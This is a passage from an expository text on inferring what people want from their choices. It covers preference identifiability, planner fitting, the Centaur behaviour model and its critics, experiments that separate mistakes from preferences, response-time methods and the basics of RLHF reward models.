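The assumptions about rewards matter even more. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the many equivalent reward functions that the theorem about γ depends on. If the rewards could be anything, an observer can explain a player's behaviour with an enormous penalty followed by an enormous benefit. That explanation isn't available when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true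 reward function is still included.

The optimistic results are therefore most relevant to narrow tasks where the observer already knows most of what the person wants. When the reward function is flexible, as in Google Maps, errors in the model of the person can be mistaken for preferences in many more ways. The bonus for the gated road in Nottingham is an example.

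## Fitting the models to real people

Researchers who simulate people can compare an inferred reward function with the one they wrote. With real people, they have only the choices, so they can measure how well a model predicts what people do but can't directly check whether it is right about what people want.

Fitting starts with a family of planners that differ in their settings, such as the discount factor γ, the planning horizon, β and the numbers in the reward function. Write θ for one combination of settings. For each θ, the researcher solves the planner to get a policy $\pi_\theta$ and works out how probable that policy makes the recorded choices. The usual score is the log-likelihood,

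$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$$

where $a_{it}$ is what person $i$ did at time $t$ and $s_{it}$ is the situation they were in. Suppose one θ gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives each of them 0.7. The products are 0.36 and 0.34, so the first θ fits slightly better.

### The cost of repeated planning

Each candidate θ requires solving the planner again. Rawat and Rust describe the classic method, which Rust published in 1988, as one search inside another. The outer search proposes a θ, and the inner calculation finds the value of every action under it. With $n$ situations, each step of the usual inner calculation takes about $n^3$ operations. If five quantities describe a situation and each has ten levels, there are 100,000 situations, and one step takes about $10^{15}$ operations. At a trillion operations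 a second, that step takes about 17 minutes, and the outer search may try hundreds of candidates.

In 1993, Hotz and Miller sped up the fitting by counting how often people take each action in each situation and using these frequencies to predict what a person will do later. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, most of the computation then has to be done only once. The frequencies are noisy when data are scarce, which makes the estimates less precise. Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by repeatedly replacing the frequencies with the fitted model's predictions and refitting.

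The shortcut also assumes that people correctly predict how they will behave later. This is false for a naive person who joins a gym expecting to exercise and then stays at home, so the shortcut in its plain form is unsuitable for the kind of planner that would explain their mistake.

### Settings that trade off

Different settings can also produce the same choices. Suppose someone chooses between a single payment now and a payment of 1 at every step, starting now and continuing indefinitely. If they discount by γ = 0.9 and look ahead without limit, the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to them. If they don't discount but ignore everything after the tenth payment, it is also worth 10. Some combinations of weaker discounting and a longer but finite horizon give 10 as well.

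| Settings | Stream of 1 per step | 20 after five steps | 20 after fifteen steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, no horizon | 10 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| γ = 0.918, horizon of 20 payments | 10 | 13.0 | 5.5 |
| No discounting, horizon of 10 payments | 10 | 20 | 0 |

All three people make the same choices between the stream and any payment now, and they slip equally often if they have the same β. But the settings differ in which choices count as mistakes. For example, all three people usually take a payment of 11 over the stream. An economist would normally call the discounter's choice a preference, whereas the person with a horizon of 10 has overlooked most of what they gave up. Economists often avoid the problem by treating γ as known. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factor.

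Researchers can find such problems before they recruit anybody. They choose settings, simulate people who have them, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the fitted settings with the originals. In the example, this check, called parameter recovery, would fail however many questions about streams the researcher asked. It would start to work once the researcher added questions about single delayed payments. For instance, a choice between 15 now and 20 after five steps separates the person who doesn't discount from the other two.

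A successful check shows that the data could be enough to work out someone's settings if they decide as the model assumes, but not that real people decide that way.

### Differences between people

Suppose half of a group takes option A 95 per cent of the time, and the other half takes option B 95 per cent of the time. A model with one set of settings for everybody can at best predict that each person will take each option half the time. Everyone will seem to be indifferent or choosing at random, although each person has a clear preference.

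The log loss that Chan and colleagues used can also score a model's predictions. It is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what the person did. The shared model averages 0.69 on this group, and a model with separate settings for each person does better, averaging 0.20. But estimating separate settings takes many choices from each person. A common compromise is to give each person their own settings but assume that these come from one distribution, so that the group's data help to estimate the settings of people who made few choices.

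Adding settings to a model tends to improve its fit to the choices used to fit it, so a fair comparison between models uses choices that weren't used to fit them. These can be later choices by the same people, choices by new people, or choices in new tasks. New tasks are the most relevant test for an assistant, because it has to apply what it infers from one task to others.

Even a perfect model can't predict every choice. If someone randomly takes the better of two options 73 per cent of the time, no model can predict their choices correctly more often than that, and the best possible average score is 0.58. Researchers can estimate this limit by asking the same question twice. This person would give the same answer both times in 61 per cent of cases, because 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61, so researchers can work back from 61 to 73. The method fails if people remember their earlier answer or have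 learned something since.

Even a model that reaches the limit may have the wrong reward function, but sometimes researchers can supply the reward themselves. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues examined where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers reasonably assumed that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. They then inferred how the players believed each serve direction affected their chances.

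### Learning the planner from data

The procedure depends on choosing a suitable family of planners. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and produce a policy that matches the person's. They could then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function to infer what the person wants on a map where the rewards are unknown.

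Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. This isn't enough to identify the person's rewards, because somebody who maximises a reward acts the same as somebody who minimises its negative, and both plan consistently. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In the first version, the observer knows the person's rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 maps and learns the planner from those. In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to a perfect planner. For this version, they first trained a network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

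The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, where moves sometimes slipped sideways. One was a perfect planner. The others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, or planners who were over- or underconfident that a move would work as intended. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The table shows what share of the maximum reward an assistant would earn for these people by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

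| Method | People without noise | Noisy people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn the planner with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assume a near-perfect planner, calculated exactly | 96% | 48% | 72% |

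Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. The clearest gain was for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning from known rewards earned 99 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption. For people without noise, though, learning was no better than assuming a perfect planner.

The last row replaces the network with an exact calculation. It earned 96 per cent for people without noise, although five of the six had a bias that it ignored. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from a neural network's inaccuracy as a planner far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That is too pessimistic as a general conclusion, since the exact method did very badly with most of the noisy people, but the result does show that a simple model with a small error can beat a flexible one that has to learn everything. Real people would be harder still, as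 nobody could observe 7,000 complete policies for one person along with the rewards behind them.

### Ten million choices

Large experiments can supply more data by combining many people's choices. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study of choices on about 13,000 pairs of gambles. They used machine learning to search for theories that psychologists could read of how people weigh money against chance. In their best readable model, this weighing could depend on which gambles people were comparing. If people do choose this way, a person's apparent attitude to risk in one choice may be a poor guide to their next choice.

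A model of gambles does not describe how people learn or explore. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and called the collection Psych-101. They then trained Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only a set of new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They counted errors only on the words that recorded people's responses, so that the model would learn to predict people rather than to complete instructions.

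Centaur takes as input the instructions and everything the person has seen and done so far, and outputs a probability for each possible response. Binz and colleagues compared it with the original Llama and with 14 established models from psychology and statistics, each designed for a particular kind of task. The scores are again averages of $-\log p$.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
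|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For new people in familiar experiments, Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. It did better than them in all but one experiment. The test with a new story replaced the spaceships in a training task with magic carpets. The training data also contained tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, and no experiments on logical reasoning.

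Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped to predict how long the person would take to make it. A statistical model based on this uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 77 per cent for one based on the specialised models.

The comparison with the specialised models is less impressive than it looks. In the three-option test, the specialised model scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 expected from random choice, and its settings came from a task with two options. In the tests on new people, each specialised model used one set of settings for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts such models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately.

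Centaur can use the choices it reads to adapt to the person who made them. In the divided group described earlier, anyone who has seen a person choose A once can predict A next time with probability 0.9, without knowing why the person chose it. That single observation improves the expected score from 0.69 to 0.31, a gain more than twice Centaur's average lead over the specialised models.

### Objections to Centaur

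Namazova and colleagues distinguish between predicting a person's next choice and behaving like a person. Suppose one of two options pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swap without warning after 50 of 100 rounds. A person notices after five rounds and switches. The rule "they will do what they did last time" predicts 98 of this person's last 99 choices correctly. But a simulated player that follows the rule never switches, and wins 50 per cent of the time, compared with the person's 77 per cent.

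To see whether Centaur had this weakness, they ran it on its own, with its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's. In a task like this one, it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to switch at random. The original Llama predicted choices less accurately but switched more convincingly. The comparison data for this task came from a simulated learner, so this part of the study doesn't measure how closely either model resembles people.

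They also used human data from the "horizon task", in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it ran on its own, it did not explore more with six choices left than with one. On a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at behaving like them.

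Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations and reached a more favourable conclusion. In their version of the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, and the two sought information to a similar degree. Both results can be right, because the groups measured different things. Centaur's average over a whole game can match people's even if its choices don't change in the right way as the game goes on. Anybody who wants to know whether people plan differently with more time left needs to look at that change.

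Another objection is that Centaur may predict choices without using the task at all. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reported that Centaur still did much better than the specialised models when crucial information was missing from the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four tasks where it had done especially well. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to press J every time, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they left only the list of keys that the person had pressed, it still beat the specialised models on two.

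Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their choices. The order to press J is weak evidence for this, because the record that followed showed a person pressing other keys, and a good predictor of that person should ignore the order. The test with only key presses is stronger evidence. A list of keys contains no rewards or descriptions of the options, so Centaur can't have used information about what the person was trying to get. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it also uses some of the content.

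Critics quoted in O'Grady (2025), *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, also object that Centaur lacks human limits, since it can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to the lack of even the most basic constraints on human thinking, and adds that Binz and colleagues never put the model through severe tests. The missing limits are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use Centaur to find people's mistakes, because a model of a forgetful person must forget in the way that person does, and Centaur can draw on the whole session.

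*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks like a person from one that doesn't. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes the claim that a model like Centaur is general.

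Binz and colleagues answer part of this in their own paper. They tested Centaur on a study in which people predicted the moves of either humans or an artificial player. Like the people in the study, it did well with the humans (64 per cent correct) and badly with the artificial player (35 per cent). This shows that the finished model is tuned to people, but not that the method can fit only people. They also describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step, so they agree with their critics that it isn't one yet.

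### Forecasts without motives

A model can predict choices well without showing whether the person wanted them, as in the example of the person who spends 99 days on boring work. Centaur's training rewards it equally for predicting choices people wanted and choices they regretted. In an experiment where people earn points, a researcher can still count mistakes because the points give a standard for judging choices, but there is usually no such standard outside the laboratory.

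In simulations, Shah and colleagues tested how well each method predicted a person's moves after the walls had changed position. The network that learned with no starting point predicted best. It predicted about 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner and 26 per cent for the exact calculation. Yet it earned just 3 per cent of the available reward, while the exact calculation earned 98 per cent. With no starting point to constrain it, the network had found a combination of planner and rewards that reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards in it were meaningless. A researcher who chose the method that predicted best, even on new maps, would have picked the worst one for finding out what the person wanted.

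Rawat and Rust point out that the standard model with shocks always fits perfectly if each action's reward is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Like the reward that moved from the bus ride to exit B, these rewards can lead to wrong predictions once circumstances change.

An inferred reward function becomes useful when circumstances change in ways nobody has seen before. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little Danish data on how people would behave under a lower tax. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues fitted a model of people's preferences about owning and trading cars, and used it to simulate other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off. A model that only copies past behaviour can't support a claim about who would be better off. Their model can, but only because they assumed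 that people chose their cars rationally.

### Finding readable models automatically

Researchers have also tried to use accurate but opaque models to find rules that people can read. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of different reliability. They gave the choices to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain them. One of its suggestions was that people count the good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert.

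This rule fitted better than the three that psychologists had originally considered, but much worse than Centaur. Its score was 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra settings and where lower is better, and Centaur's was 72.5. The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a mixture,

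$$\text{score} = \sigma \times \text{reliability-weighted ratings} + (1-\sigma) \times \text{number of good ratings}$$

where the weights for the four experts are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The mixture scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. This method, called scientific regret minimisation, normally needs a very large dataset to train the opaque model. Here fewer than 100 people took part, because Centaur had already learned from other experiments.

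When the researchers fitted the readable models to each person separately for this analysis, a rule with a couple of settings did as well as Centaur. But they designed and scored the final rule on the same participants, so it still needs a test on new ones.

A readable rule lets us identify which choices are mistakes if we know the person's goal. Suppose the person wants the better product, and the four experts, when they prefer one product to the other, are independently right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. If only the most reliable expert likes product A and only the two least reliable like B, the odds that A is better are about 2.6 to 1. Somebody who counts ratings picks B, which is a mistake. Somebody with σ = 0.8 gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.7, and picks A. If all three other experts like B, B is probably better. The person with σ = 0.8 switches to B, but somebody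 with σ = 1 stays with A and makes the opposite mistake. Centaur could predict all of these choices without showing that they come from different ways of using the same ratings.

Two other approaches appeared in 2025. Li Ji-An and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one choice to the next, with only one to four memory units. These small networks can still predict choices well, and researchers can plot how each win or loss changes a network's memory to see what strategy it follows. Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues had a language model write short programs to predict choices, keep the most accurate ones, and revise them. Psychologists can read and criticise the resulting code. Both approaches can reveal strategies that nobody had thought to include in the family of planners. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human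 Cognition* (2026), models like Centaur should help in the same way with studies of how people understand computer code.

These methods have mostly worked on tasks where the goal is known to be winning points or picking the better product. If the goal were unknown, even a readable rule would be ambiguous. For example, a high σ might mean that someone trusts the most reliable expert too much, or that they like the same products as that expert.

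## Experiments that separate mistakes from preferences

To find out why someone always follows the most reliable expert, an experimenter can show them how often each expert has been right and let them choose again. Someone who had overrated the expert would probably change some choices, while someone who shares the expert's taste would have no reason to. The experimenter still has to assume that the second choice is closer to what the person wants, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some assumption is needed. But this assumption is easier to defend than a complete theory of how people decide.

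### Letting people reconsider

Expected utility theory rests on axioms, rules that consistent choices should follow. People have broken these rules in decades of experiments. A person who breaks a rule may disagree with it, or may want to follow it and fail. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a violation as a mistake if the person wouldn't keep it after understanding what the rule and their choices imply.

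The experimenters first offered 110 people, mostly students, the chance to let various rules choose for them. One rule requires somebody who picks lottery A from A, B and C to also pick A from A and B. If the experimenters later paid out on this rule, anyone who had accepted it would get A automatically, and anyone who had refused it would choose between A and B themselves. Nobody knew in advance which lotteries a rule would apply to, so people had little reason to accept one unless they wanted it to hold generally.

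The participants then chose between lotteries that tend to make people break the rules. For example, someone might prefer a 40 per cent chance of $6 to a 20 per cent chance of $10, but pick the $10 lottery when a 20 per cent chance of $7 is also available. The $7 lottery is plainly worse than the $10 one, so adding it shouldn't change which of the other two they prefer. Finally, the experimenters showed people every conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

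On average, about 85 per cent of people accepted each rule, but those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who refused it. The table shows how people resolved the conflicts.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore irrelevant extra options | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
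| Ignore changes to a part that both lotteries share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Choose the same way after mixing both lotteries with a third (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of the larger prizes (dominance) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Reversed versions of the rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The reversed rules test whether people simply follow any rule they are given. One requires somebody who picks A over B to pick B over A next time. Only about one person in ten accepted such a rule. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule by changing one or the other, they changed their choices 79 per cent of the time for the sensible rules and 36 per cent of the time for the reversed ones. The difference supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's view that many violations are mistakes, but people still often changed their choices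 to fit rules that make no sense.

The result is also much less secure for some rules than for others. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data so that people with many violations no longer counted for more. People corrected violations of the sensible version significantly more often than violations of the reversed one for only two rules, the one about extra options and the one about A, B and C. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 new people, testing only the rule about extra options. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the sensible version and 7 per cent of their violations of the reversed one. However, 51 per cent of participants had accepted the reversed version, which suggests that many didn't understand it.

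The independence rule is the most disputed. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of the cases where the two conflicted, whether the rule was independence or its reversal. Humphrey and Kruse reported in 2024 that people kept violating independence even after hearing the arguments for it. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who violate independence are better understood as rejecting it, but they also suggest that people may not recognise violations of complicated rules. The difference matters for an assistant because a violation expresses a preference under the first explanation and is an undetected mistake under the second.

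The results for dominance suggest that people miss their own mistakes. Dominance was the most popular rule, accepted by 90 per cent of participants, and someone who likes money has no obvious reason to want worse chances of the larger prizes. Yet people corrected only 29 per cent of their violations. Keeping a choice after a chance to reconsider is therefore weak evidence that the person wants it.

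Changing a choice doesn't prove that the original was a mistake either. In the online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while people with above-average scores did both about equally often. The rule may have helped people who found the choices difficult, or they may have deferred to it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both Nielsen and Rehbeck's method and Humphrey and Kruse's involve some "education" or "preaching".

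### Removing the supposed cause

Another way to test whether a choice expresses a preference is to remove what the preference is supposed to be about. People tend to value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at less than its average payout of $22.50. The pattern reverses for losses. Many economists interpret this as an attitude to risk. If they are right, the pattern should disappear when there is no risk.

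Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes with $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, the person gets the contents of one box picked at random. In the "mirror" version, they get the average amount per box, which is $22.50 for certain. Both versions require the same arithmetic. Someone who values the mirror version at $18 can't be expressing a dislike of risk, so they must have made a mistake.

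People valued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, and those whose valuations of mirrors were furthest off tended to show the pattern most strongly in lotteries. Oprea concludes that the pattern is mostly mistakes people make because the options are complex, and that policymakers shouldn't treat it as a taste. This inference assumes that people understood the mirrors were riskless, and that similar errors in the two tasks have a similar cause.

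Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, dispute the first assumption. They found that 75 per cent of the participants made errors on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while valuations of lotteries still showed the usual pattern. Simonsohn adds on the research blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance. In earlier studies, the figure was about 3 per cent.

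Confusion could produce the pattern even if attitudes to risk played no part. Somebody who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50. If the same people answer carelessly in both tasks, that would also explain why errors in the two tasks are correlated.

In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea objects that the questions were meant to train people, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. Among people who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still showed the pattern and still correlated strongly with that of lotteries. About three quarters of the departures from the true value were in the direction the pattern predicts.

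These results don't rule out carelessness, because a few careless people can shift an average without changing the median. Random answers between $0 and $25 would also overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 nine times out of ten, so most errors would be in the predicted direction. A better test is a simple choice between $2.50 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of $25, since random answers would then split evenly. George Wu ran an experiment with simple choices in 2025. People took risks more readily for unlikely gains than for likely ones but showed no such difference with mirrors, which suggests that risk itself contributes to the pattern.

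Even a response to risk can be a mistake. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the pattern can appear without risk but denies that this refutes prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky themselves wrote that such departures from expected utility have "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they derived the departures from general principles of perception that also apply to riskless judgments. Wakker points to his 2001 work with Han Bleichrodt and Jose Luis Pinto, which treats the pattern as irrational and removes its effects from people's choices to estimate what they really want. This amounts to using prospect theory as the planner.

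### Measuring how long people take

Experimenters could ask people how sure they are that a choice is right for them. If the choice is between lotteries, people may instead report how sure they are of winning. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* addresses this possible confusion. The time people take to choose is a less direct sign of doubt, but it doesn't depend on how they interpret a question.

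The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to human memory in 1978, treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. A running total $x$ starts at 0 and changes according to

$$dx = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The drift $v$ is how quickly the evidence favours option A on average, and σ is the size of the random fluctuations $dW$. The person picks A if the total reaches $+a$ first and B if it reaches $-a$ first. A cautious person has a large $a$ and waits for more evidence. The probability of picking A and the mean time taken are

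$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/\sigma^2}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first formula is the Boltzmann model, with $2va/\sigma^2$ in place of β times the reward gap. Choices alone reveal only the product of $v$ and $a$, for a given σ. Suppose σ is 1 for two people:

| Person | Drift $v$ | Boundary $a$ | Picks A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, little caution | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
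| Weak evidence, great caution | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |

An observer who knows only the two people's choices can't tell them apart. An observer who also knows their response times can solve for both settings, $v$ and $a$. The 73 per cent implies that $va$ is 0.5 for both people. The mean times then imply that $a/v$ is 0.5 for the first person and 8 for the second, which gives the values in the table. With real people, researchers also have to allow for the time it takes to see the options and press a button.

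A high drift can mean that somebody cares a lot about the difference between A and B, or that they are good at noticing it. Researchers could separate these two explanations by first measuring the person's drift in a task with known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did for β.

Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can reveal preferences without any assumption about the distribution of the noise. They assume that the person perceives some difference in value between the options each time, that the average of these differences is their true preference, and that they decide faster when the difference is larger. Let $P_A$ be how often they pick A, and let $F_A(t)$ be the share of those choices that they make within time $t$. If

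$$P_A F_A(t) \ge P_B F_B(t)$$

for every $t$, then the person doesn't prefer B on average. The condition means that, whatever the time limit, they pick A within it at least as often as B. Since faster choices reflect larger differences, the differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B, and so the average can't favour B.

Suppose that A seems better by 1 on 60 per cent of occasions and B seems better by 2 on the rest. The person picks A more often, but the average difference is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so they prefer B. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that they prefer A. An observer who also looked at response times would not conclude this, because the person picks B faster and the condition therefore fails for short times. In the simple drift-diffusion model, choices of A and B have the same distribution of times, so the condition always holds for the option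 that the person picks more often.

Response times are especially useful when preferences are strong. With $a$ and σ both equal to 1, increasing the drift from 2 to 3 raises the probability of choosing A only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent, a difference that takes many choices to detect, but the mean response time falls from 0.48 to 0.33. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Shen Li and colleagues (2024) used response times to learn preferences from fewer questions. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, their method found the best option more reliably with response times than without. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Ayush Sawarni and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to more flexible reward models and tested it on preferences between images.

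A fast choice can reflect a strong preference or a lack of care. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who changed their choices to fit the independence rule first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have felt more strongly, but people who were less careful would also click sooner. Response times also can't reveal confident mistakes. A person who thinks the cart's buttons are reversed may press the wrong one quickly every time, which could be misread as a strong preference for the wrong object.

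### Checking decisions against outcomes

In New York City, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. One risk of release is that the defendant won't return to court. A judge who detains many low-risk defendants may be bad at predicting who will return, or may have other aims. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Ashesh Rambachan (2024) works out when records of decisions and outcomes can distinguish these explanations.

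Among defendants for whom a judge has the same aims, only the risk of missing court differs. A judge who predicts as well as the available information allows will release the defendants below some level of risk and detain those above it, so the average risk in any released group should be no higher than in any detained group. This holds even if the judge knows things about the defendants that the researcher doesn't.

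Nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, so Rambachan bounds the risk by comparing judges. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, of every 100 defendants with clean records, a lenient judge releases 95, of whom 8 miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed it, the total would be at most 13. A strict judge releases only 60 of every 100, of whom 3 miss court. At most 10 of the 40 defendants the strict judge detains would therefore have missed it, so their average risk is at most 25 per cent.

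Suppose the same strict judge also releases some defendants who have missed court before, and 40 per cent of them miss it again. The judge has released people with an average risk of 40 per cent and detained others with an average risk of at most 25 per cent. No single risk cut-off can explain this, so if the judge has the same aims for both groups, the judge must be making prediction mistakes.

Using this kind of test, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of the New York judges made systematic prediction mistakes. They responded too little to differences in risk between defendants, especially at the extremes. He also estimates that an algorithm would improve on the judges' decisions in the cases where they made these mistakes.

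The test requires the researcher to say which characteristics can affect a judge's aims. Rambachan allows some, such as a defendant's age or race, to affect those aims directly, and assumes that the others matter only as evidence of risk. If the judge in the example wanted to detain people with clean records for a reason other than risk, the same decisions wouldn't be mistakes. That seems unlikely, but in other professions mistakes are harder to tell from preferences. A doctor who orders too few tests for older patients may underestimate their risk of disease, or may think that treatment would do them less good.

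### Designing the task

An experimenter who can choose the task can look for one where the competing explanations predict different behaviour. To study limits on thinking this way, Dubey and colleagues score each task by its expected information gain, which is how much it should reduce the researcher's uncertainty about a person's limits. Chan and colleagues used the same quantity, mutual information, to compare biases, but Dubey and colleagues calculate it for each task before anyone attempts the task.

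Suppose a researcher thinks a person is equally likely to look one, two or three steps ahead, so the researcher's uncertainty is log 3, or 1.10 nats. A one-step task provides no information, because all three kinds of person behave the same in it. A two-step task can at best separate those who look one step ahead from the rest, which would reduce the uncertainty by 0.64 nats on average. A three-step task could separate all three kinds and remove the full 1.10 nats.

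Dubey and colleagues applied this to Callaway's task of clicking to reveal hidden rewards. Their simulated players have a planning horizon and a limited memory. Players lose a point for each click, and they forget the oldest rewards once they have revealed more than they can remember. A short-sighted player and a forgetful one can both neglect distant rewards, so a task that measures one limit well may be poor at separating the two.

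To calculate the gain, the researchers simulate many players in each version of the task and work out what an observer would infer from their clicks. This is slow, so Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the inferences. Its results put the tasks in nearly the same order with much less computation. No version was best for every purpose, because the task expected to be most informative isn't always the one that gives the most accurate estimates or makes the most efficient use of data.

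The same calculation can show when further observation won't help. For the person at the station, who may search too little for exit B or may dislike searching, watching more of the same choices has an expected gain of 0. Suppose the experimenter instead tells the person that finding B takes one minute. Assume that someone who had overestimated the effort would now look for B with probability 0.9, and someone who dislikes searching would do so with probability 0.1. The expected gain is then 0.37, a little over half the initial uncertainty of 0.69. But those probabilities are assumptions about how people respond to new information. Someone who searches too little out of habit might ignore the information, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that they dislike searching.

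## Language models and human preference data

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developers train a second network, called the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

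The usual formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, has no separate reward model but uses the same formula. Both methods assume that raters err only at random, and less often when one answer is much better.

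### Raters who don't check everything

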